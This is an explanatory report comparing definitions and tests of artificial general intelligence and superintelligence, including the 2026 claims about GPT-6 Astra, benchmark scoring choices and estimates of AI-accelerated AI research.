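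A profile can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in a list of tasks. A chatbot with poor long-term memory may still do many office tasks if somebody gives it the relevant files each time. Its task scores look fine, so a tester finds the weakness only by checking memory separately.

However, tests designed for people make assumptions that may be false for machines. Legg and Hutter point out that a psychologist can assume that a person taking an IQ test is not just a collection of special programs for answering IQ questions. A computer taking the test could be just such a collection. A profile can also penalise a harmless difference. The psychologist David Wechsler redesigned intelligence tests partly because existing ones relied so heavily on language that they put deaf people at a disadvantage. Similarly, a machine that could not hear might score badly on one ability and still do almost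 any job by communicating in writing.

Neither this family of definitions nor Chollet's specifies how independent an AGI must be. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that both leave open whether doing tasks on request is enough. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires a high degree of autonomy.

### Three imagined systems

The differences are easier to see with the same three machines tested against every definition.

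The *office system* does every desk job that exists today as well as the people who do it. It learns nothing after its developers finish training it.

The *trade learner* starts with no trade. It can learn any trade, from plumbing to law, but it takes as long as a person would to learn each one. It has a robot body for the trades that need one.

The *median system* does every mental task as well as the median adult, and never as well as an expert.

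| Definition | Office system | Trade learner | Median system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level: median performance on most cognitive tasks | Yes | Not until it has learned them | Yes |
| OpenAI charter | Only if desk work is most of the valuable work and the system beats people at it unsupervised | Not at first, and later only if lower cost counts as outperforming | No |
| Chollet: human efficiency at learning new skills | No | Yes | Unknown |
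| Legg–Hutter formula | No pass mark; probably a low score | No pass mark; probably a higher score | No pass mark; score unknown |
| Human-style profile of a well-educated adult | No | Not until it has an adult's general knowledge | No |

The office system could replace a large share of the workforce, yet Chollet would see it as a fixed product of its developers' intelligence. It would also score poorly on the Legg–Hutter formula, because it couldn't adapt to even a simple unfamiliar game. Its developers might retrain it every month, and it would then seem to customers to keep learning. Chollet anticipates this by distinguishing what a system can handle by itself from what it can handle with its developer's help.

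The trade learner looks unimpressive for years because it takes as long as a human apprentice to become useful. But Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that a machine with human intelligence could be reproduced "without a 20-year educational process". Once one copy has qualified as an electrician, a company can make a million more if it has the hardware. A system that only matches people at learning could therefore change the economy more than the median system, even though the median system passes the human-level test from the start.

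The median system is probably what many people imagine when they hear "human-level AI", but it fails the charter's test. Most jobs that need training go to people who are much better at them than the median adult, so few employers would want the system for skilled work. Chollet's definition does not settle whether it is AGI, because the description covers how well the system performs but not how much practice it needed.

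Someone worried about unemployment should care most about the office system, or about copies of the trade learner, while someone studying how minds work might find the trade learner far more interesting than the office system. Asking whether each system is really AGI would not help either person much.

### Which humans?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot serve as a theoretical definition because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is also no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to combine the results, and no fixed limit on the time or equipment the person and the machine may use. Majumdar concludes that the phrase is a "sociological comparison" and doesn't describe a property of a machine.

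Majumdar instead proposes that any claim of AGI specify four things: the set of tasks, how often each task comes up, the scoring rule and the resources available. Task frequency is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether the same system passes or fails. Suppose a system scores 90 at writing and 40 at planning, and the pass mark is 60. If 80% of the tasks are writing and the rest are planning, its average is 80 and it passes. If only 20% are writing, its average is 50 and it fails.

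This shows that "human-level" is incomplete by itself, but a definition can complete it by naming the median adult, or a well-educated adult with a laptop and a week to finish. Horses differ in strength too, and James Watt still settled on a figure for one horsepower that engineers could use. The choice of human will be partly arbitrary, but people can then check whether a machine meets that standard.

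Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. In the example above, the average is exactly 60 when 40% of the tasks are writing, so the system fails if the average drops any further. Every pass mark creates cases like this, and the usual remedy is to report the score as well as the verdict.

According to one technical result, no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case. Evaluators can still test a particular system and become fairly confident about it, as engineers do with other software that they can't fully verify.

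### Is any intelligence general?

Some critics think the main problem is the word "general". The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, likewise regard people as specialists.

Chollet offers some of the best evidence for this view, although he still uses the word. People can find close to the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple algorithm. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. They also struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or to plan more than a few years ahead.

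Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, including in places human bodies did not evolve for, and people who are good at one of these tend to be good at the others. But no one is fit enough to survive on Venus. Human fitness is general across the things people do, but very specialised compared with everything physically possible. Chollet thinks the same is true of the mind, so he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense".

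Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this is a contradiction in terms. They think people reason in a circle by defining generality by what humans can do and then holding up humans as the perfect example. Humans can't navigate by echolocation, as some animals do, and we don't usually count that against our generality.

The circularity is real, but ordinary uses of "general" have the same limits. General practitioners and general stores cover a wider range than specialists, though not everything, and the word is useful because it makes that comparison. Goertzel took this position when he explained the name, saying that every real system has limits but some are more general than others.

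Goldfeder and colleagues argue against Legg and Hutter that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments. That is true, but Legg and Hutter do not require it. Their formula scores an agent on whatever performance it achieves, so one agent can be more intelligent than another while failing in most environments. The objection works better against a claim that AGI could do anything.

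Goldfeder and colleagues also care about the word because researchers who believe that humans are general may treat copying human abilities as the final goal and overlook useful tasks that no human can do. AlphaFold supports their concern, since no human could predict protein structures as well as it does. But a developer can pursue human breadth and superhuman protein prediction in separate projects, as Google DeepMind has done.

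## Testing whether a system is AGI

To test whether a system is AGI, somebody has to choose the tasks, find people to compare it with and set a pass mark. Google DeepMind has published a grading scheme and a plan for measuring mental abilities, and another group of researchers has devised a score out of 100. These methods gained practical importance in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra and two industry leaders announced that AGI had arrived.

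### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first posted their scheme for classifying AI systems in 2023. They modelled it on the standard levels for self-driving cars, which engineers and regulators use to discuss partial progress. The scheme is a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and a row for each level of performance.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
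|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
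| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that a system outperforms. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill as the comparison group, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes "Competent" a higher standard than it sounds. If 5% of adults can program, a system at the 50th percentile of programmers programs better than about 97.5% of all adults.

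A system's overall level is the highest level it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but it may be superhuman at a few. The chatbots of 2023 counted only as "Emerging AGI" because they were still at that level on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

"Levels of AGI" also places other people's definitions on its grid. It matches Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI already existed in 2023 with Level 1, the usual human-level definition with Level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter with Level 4. Two people who use the term "AGI" can therefore mean systems three levels apart.

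The grid is more useful as a vocabulary than as a test because it has no task list or pass mark. Morris and colleagues expected the pass mark to be very high, though probably below 100%, and wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. With such a benchmark, showing that a system falls short of a level is easier than showing that it has reached one. Testers can show that it falls short by finding a few ordinary things that people can do and it can't, but a finding that it has reached the level holds only until somebody thinks of a task that it fails.

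Morris and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what users get out of it. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people. In practice it may have been only Competent, since many users could not write the instructions that produced its best pictures. When deciding whether a system is AGI, they count what it can do, even if nobody has deployed it.

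### DeepMind's plan for a cognitive profile

In March 2026, a DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers proposed a method of measurement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides thinking into ten faculties. The eight basic ones are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

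Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. They would keep the tasks private so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would check the results. Evaluators would then produce a profile showing what percentage of the human sample the system beats in each faculty.

The people in the sample would be representative adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The 2023 scheme instead compares a system only with people who have the skill. A system that programs as well as the median programmer would be at the 50th percentile under the 2023 scheme, but would beat nearly everyone in the new sample. Anyone who reports that a system is "at the 90th percentile" should also say which people it was compared with.

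Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for three imaginary systems. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and they do not set a pass mark for AGI. They argue that a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median in all of them would probably do well in many settings. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in every faculty, they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

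Burnell and colleagues also discuss whether to test a model alone or with its software and tools. They favour testing the whole system, because people use the whole system and outsiders often can't separate the parts. But tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. They suggest that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

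### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, gives each system an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI. The score covers ten domains of mental ability, each worth 10 percentage points. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on which mental abilities go together in people. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now draw on the theory.

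| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Update a short list of numbers and repeat it | 2 | 4 |
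| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

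GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, including seven in reasoning and six each in mathematics and auditory processing. It gained nothing in either kind of long-term memory. Neither model earned any of the points for not inventing facts.

Hendrycks and his co-authors specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand and write new questions if the old ones leak into training data. But this flexibility means two careful graders may give the same system different scores. The examples are also specific to English.

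In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released many stronger models. The 57% score is for a model from 2025, so it can't be used as Astra's score.

Developers can partly work around the missing memory. They let a model take in a huge amount of text at once, such as all of a company's code, so it doesn't have to remember it from last time. They also connect the model to a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues, however, would count built-in tools as part of the system. A workaround that works is as useful to an employer as a memory, but rereading everything is expensive and becomes impractical when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

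### Adding scores and multiplying them

Suppose a system gets full marks in nine of ten equally weighted domains and none in the tenth, long-term memory storage. If an evaluator adds up the points, the system scores 9 × 10% = 90%. If the evaluator instead multiplies the same domain scores, with full marks counting as 1, the system scores 1⁹ × 0 = 0.

Adding domain scores assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, while multiplying them assumes that every domain is indispensable. The right assumption depends on the job. A system that translates unrelated letters has little need to remember earlier ones, but a personal assistant needs to remember past conversations. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge the problem, noting that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile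 of domain scores with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, explores the options between adding and multiplying with a formula called the generalised mean:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores, and lowering *p* increases the penalty for weak domains. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains even more. Using slightly earlier data, Fourati reports GPT-5 scores of 58%, 16% and 0% for these three settings.

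Even the 16% depends on a technical choice. GPT-5 scores zero in one domain, which makes its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the same GPT-5 scores would give about 8%.

Fourati's preferred score averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. This is a reasonable compromise, but small changes in scores near zero still affect it strongly. In the example with nine perfect domains, raising memory from 0% to 10% increases the ordinary average from 90% to 91% and the geometric mean from 0% to 79%. Few people would say the system had gone from useless to nearly general. An evaluator who needs a short summary could report the average and the lowest domain score together, so that readers at least know something is missing.

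### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing that day with those words. In an interview about the model, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang's announcement followed.

AGI Society, a research organisation, examined both claims a week after the release. Neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or test, so AGI Society assessed Astra against many of the tests that researchers have proposed, beginning with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Nobody had run some of these tests on Astra, and for the imitation game AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

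The published results were strong but uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a low score may only mean that the tasks were very hard. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

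### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The result that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of the puzzles that Chollet designed to measure efficient learning. Its turn-based games have no instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game.

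ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, meaning the software that connects the model to the games:

- In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra chooses what to write in its notes and carries those notes forward. Its best score was 62.7%.
- In the provider adapter, OpenAI's software also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. Its best score was 99.9%.

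The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%.

The same model produced both scores, although The Next Web's headline attributes the higher one to the harness. The adapter let Astra keep its own earlier reasoning and did not supply solutions. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes between moves would also play worse. The 99.9% reported in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is a fair measure of Astra with the features OpenAI designed for it, but the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too.

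Astra also learned the games efficiently. With the adapter and the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median for people who completed the level, so it left out anyone who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

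Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models in May 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Those figures may come from either harness, so they don't show how far models have improved on Astra's 62.7%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that top systems get nearly everything right, but ARC-AGI-3 did so within a few months.

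ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that saturation would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after testing Astra. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a small part of that ability, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike running a school or settling a dispute between neighbours. A system must be able to learn the games to meet ARC Prize's definition, but it might do so and still fail to learn many other things.

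### The Marcus–Brundage tasks and the Remote Labor Index

In 2022 Gary Marcus proposed a very different kind of test, consisting of five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that he wanted a single system to succeed at three or more of them.

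Marcus later drew up a list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The list kept his earlier tasks involving a film, a novel, a program and proofs, and added learning a new video game, writing accurate short biographies and writing legal briefs without invented cases. The last three tasks are to produce Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays and Nobel-level scientific discoveries. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight or more tasks as strong evidence of generality.

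Some of Astra's results are relevant to this list. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, and OpenAI has used Astra to convert a major proof into a form that a computer can check, but most of the list remains. The pass mark is also above human level, because only seven tasks are below prize standard. A system that completed all seven would still need to produce a prize-level book, screenplay or discovery, which almost no reader of this report could do. So although passing would be impressive evidence, failing would not show that a system is less general than a person.

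*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by evaluators. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

Because the index counts finished projects, it can give a low score to a system that does most of the work well. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it completes only about 35% of ten-step projects without an error. A person who checked each step might get much more value from the agent than the score implies. But someone who wants to hand over a project and receive a finished product needs every step to be right, and OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be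 "highly autonomous."

### Results from several systems

Shortly after the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

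Whether a system is AGI depends on the range of tasks that one system can do. If three systems each do a different 30% of all cognitive tasks, together they cover 90%, but none of them is close to general. Similarly, a list of the best result on every benchmark, regardless of which model achieved it, describes the AI industry rather than any one system. The industry has had superhuman chess engines and protein predictors for years, but none of them is an AGI.

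A developer could combine the three systems into one product that sends each request to the right specialist. Testing the product as a single system would then be reasonable, in line with Burnell and colleagues' approach. The test would have to include cases where the product chose the wrong specialist, or where a task required combining what two specialists had learned, because adding up the systems' separate scores would miss those failures.

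### The argument for AGI, definition by definition

Any claim that Astra is AGI can be written as an argument with two premises:

1. A system is AGI if it meets definition *D*.
2. GPT-6 Astra meets definition *D*.

If both are true, Astra is AGI. Test results can support the claim that Astra meets *D*, but no benchmark can show that *D* is the right definition. The argument also fails if *D* changes halfway through. For example, someone might show that Astra beats educated adults at many tasks and conclude that it has the abilities of an educated adult. That conclusion doesn't follow, because beating educated adults at many tasks is a much easier standard than having their abilities.

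*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined a similar claim about the AI systems of 2024 and 2025. A definition based on task performance supported the claim, but definitions based on psychological profiles and on learning new skills did not. The economic evidence was insufficient. Astra's results change part of this assessment.

| Definition *D* | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
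|---|---|---|
| Median human performance on most cognitive tasks | Plausibly | Strong results in many areas, but no agreed list of tasks |
| Human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks | Not shown | Many abilities remain untested |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Human efficiency at learning new skills | Partly | Better than the human baseline, but only in one kind of game |
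| Legg–Hutter formula | No verdict | The formula has no pass mark |
| Profile of a well-educated adult | Not shown | Requires full marks in all ten domains, including long-term memory |

The verdict under the charter's definition is the most awkward for OpenAI, because Franzen describes that definition as the company's long-sought goal. It requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. On the Remote Labor Index, Astra only had to equal them, and it did so on about a fifth of projects. The index is an imperfect sample of the economy. Freelance projects may be harder than routine office work, but they are done entirely on a computer, which should make them easier for Astra than nursing or plumbing.

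Astra's learning is harder to judge, because Chollet's definition takes account of what a system already knows and how much it has practised, and outsiders don't know how many similar games were in Astra's training. Still, a sceptic who cited the ARC puzzles in 2025 as something AI could not do should now accept that Astra learns this kind of game at least as efficiently as people do.

### The best case on each side

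The best case for calling Astra AGI is that its critics hold it to standards that no person meets. The Remote Labor Index compares it with a different professional for each project. An ordinary adult asked to edit a video, design a building and analyse a company's data would probably match the professionals on almost none of it. Astra's 21% may be far better. It can also do advanced mathematics and learn unfamiliar games without instructions. Its memory limitations may not disqualify it either, because some people with brain damage can't form new long-term memories but can still reason and hold a conversation, and we don't call their intelligence narrow.

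The best case against calling Astra AGI is that its most impressive results come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model a genuine advance but expects many problems with open-ended real-world work. He thinks the main unknown is how robust its abilities are. The gap between nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and about 21% on freelance projects fits his prediction. A person with severe amnesia is still intelligent but would find it very hard to learn a new job, which is one of the main things people expect an AGI to do.

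The case for calling Astra "AGI" is defensible under the median-human definition but not under the definition in OpenAI's own charter. Brockman's claim would be much easier to assess if he had named the definition he had in mind, listed the jobs it covers and published how often Astra, without supervision, does them better than people.

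## Superintelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so its definitions come from people trying to work out what might follow human-level machines. They agree that it would be much better than humans at almost everything, but disagree about which humans to compare it with.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

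The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced Good's term with "superintelligence" in his 2014 book of that name. He defined it as an intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom among these domains. A machine that made great discoveries in physics but could not tell when a colleague was upset would therefore not meet the definition.

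El Louadi and Ben Romdhane use both "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence", and reserve the second term for a machine that can also improve its own architecture. I. J. Good inferred that ability from his definition, because a machine that is better than everyone at all intellectual work is also better at designing machines. Such a machine might lack the hardware or permission to rebuild itself, but it would be no less intelligent.

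Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. An example is a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a real one. It could do the thinking for a five-year doctorate in about four and a half hours.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that are so well organised that together they far outperform any existing group. An example is a research institute staffed by millions of human-level AIs that share every result immediately.
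- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the gap with the one between people and other animals. A chimpanzee with a thousand years to study would still not learn algebra.

A test for superintelligence needs a time limit to detect the speed form, because without one the simulated brain would score the same as the person it was copied from. A speed superintelligence would also have to be enormously faster than a person at everything a person can do. Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself and was simply faster. That speed is useful, but Astra does badly at some things people can do.

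### AGI, superintelligence and the theoretical limit

*From AGI to ASI*, the June 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, places three kinds of system on one scale of intelligence.

| System | Standard | Can anyone build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AGI | The median person on most cognitive tasks | Probably |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Better than large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks | Unknown, but no known theoretical barrier |
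| Universal AI | The highest possible average score across all computable tasks | No, only approximations |

Their standard for superintelligence is much higher than Bostrom's because it compares the machine with organisations. They illustrate it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem for them.

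A system that matched human experts in every field without exceeding them would fall between AGI and ASI on this scale. Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, since no single person is an expert in everything. Anyone who announces a superintelligence should therefore say whether it outperforms a typical expert, the best expert or a whole research field.

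Universal AI is the theoretical agent AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter formula. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates those weights as new observations arrive and chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward. It has the highest average score across all environments, but a specialized agent can beat it in a particular one.

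AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody can build, shows that a superintelligence could be far more intelligent than people and still far below the theoretical maximum. Some limits would apply to any machine. A superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light or solve mathematically unsolvable problems. If it designed a drug, it might still have to wait months to see how patients responded.

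Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. For example, a system might beat 99% of people at programming, translation and recall, but only 20% at planning and at learning a job over several months. If developers raise the last two figures to 50%, the system may qualify as a median-level AGI, though it was already far above the median at the other three tasks. Computers also have built-in advantages. Current models can take in several books in seconds, and a developer can copy a model exactly, including everything it has learned.

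### Would AGI lead quickly to superintelligence?

Many people who expect AGI also expect superintelligence soon after it. Their reasoning updates Good's:

1. An AGI can do AI research.
2. Many fast copies of it would speed up that research.
3. No barrier near the human level would stop the improvement.
4. So superintelligence would follow AGI quickly.

#### Can an AGI do AI research?

An AGI, as usually defined, would not necessarily be able to do AI research. The definition requires a system to match the median adult on most tasks, and the median adult can't do AI research.

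Real AI systems have uneven abilities, and they happen to be strong at the skills AI research needs, such as programming and mathematics. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that AI was automating some components of AI research, though people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

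AI can already do part of the job, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. The premise requires AI to do every stage, because if one stage still needs a person, that person's pace limits how fast the rest can go.

#### Would many fast copies speed up the research?

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting results. If AI makes coding instant, they can work at most twice as fast. Experiments also need computer time, which adding copies of a researcher does not provide. And research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

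They reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, after about 15 months a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost. Training that many people would take far longer. However, this would add only thinking capacity, and the extra researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

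The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which gave them internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

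Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, based on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

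Google's October report, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

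These statements are compatible. AI might do a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, so overall progress stays at the same pace. The situation could also have changed in six weeks. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but they differed in how they balanced speed and depth, so the number of releases does not show that research had become four times faster.

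METR's figure implies a surprisingly large change in how fast researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the change roughly as follows:

- Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods. If AI speeds up only the second, the methods have to improve by more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. If the two normally contribute equally, for example, the methods have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
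- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the output without more computing power then takes 3² = 9 times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore settles on a figure of about ten.

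A factor of ten would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. That resembles Bostrom's speed superintelligence, but only for one kind of work. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

The result is sensitive to the second assumption. If labour mattered half as much as computing power, output would grow with the cube root of labour, and tripling output would take 27 times as much labour. That is well above the figure the staff give, so AI assistance alone would be a less convincing explanation of the doubling.

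The evidence makes the second premise plausible at one company. It does not show that the effect is general, and outsiders can't check the most important part of the evidence.

#### Is there a barrier near the human level?

Goertzel told Musser that the human level of intelligence is "an arbitrary point". Human brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Chess engines, for example, kept improving after they passed the best human players.

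A chess engine can learn by playing itself because chess has exact rules. A language model learns mostly from what people have written, so it may be limited to human ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the "abstraction barrier" and illustrate it with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on a vast amount of text containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

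Developers trying to build superintelligence face an "evaluation problem". To improve a system, they need to tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes difficult once the system's answers are better than anything they could produce. Nobody has found a way to do this that works across all kinds of task.

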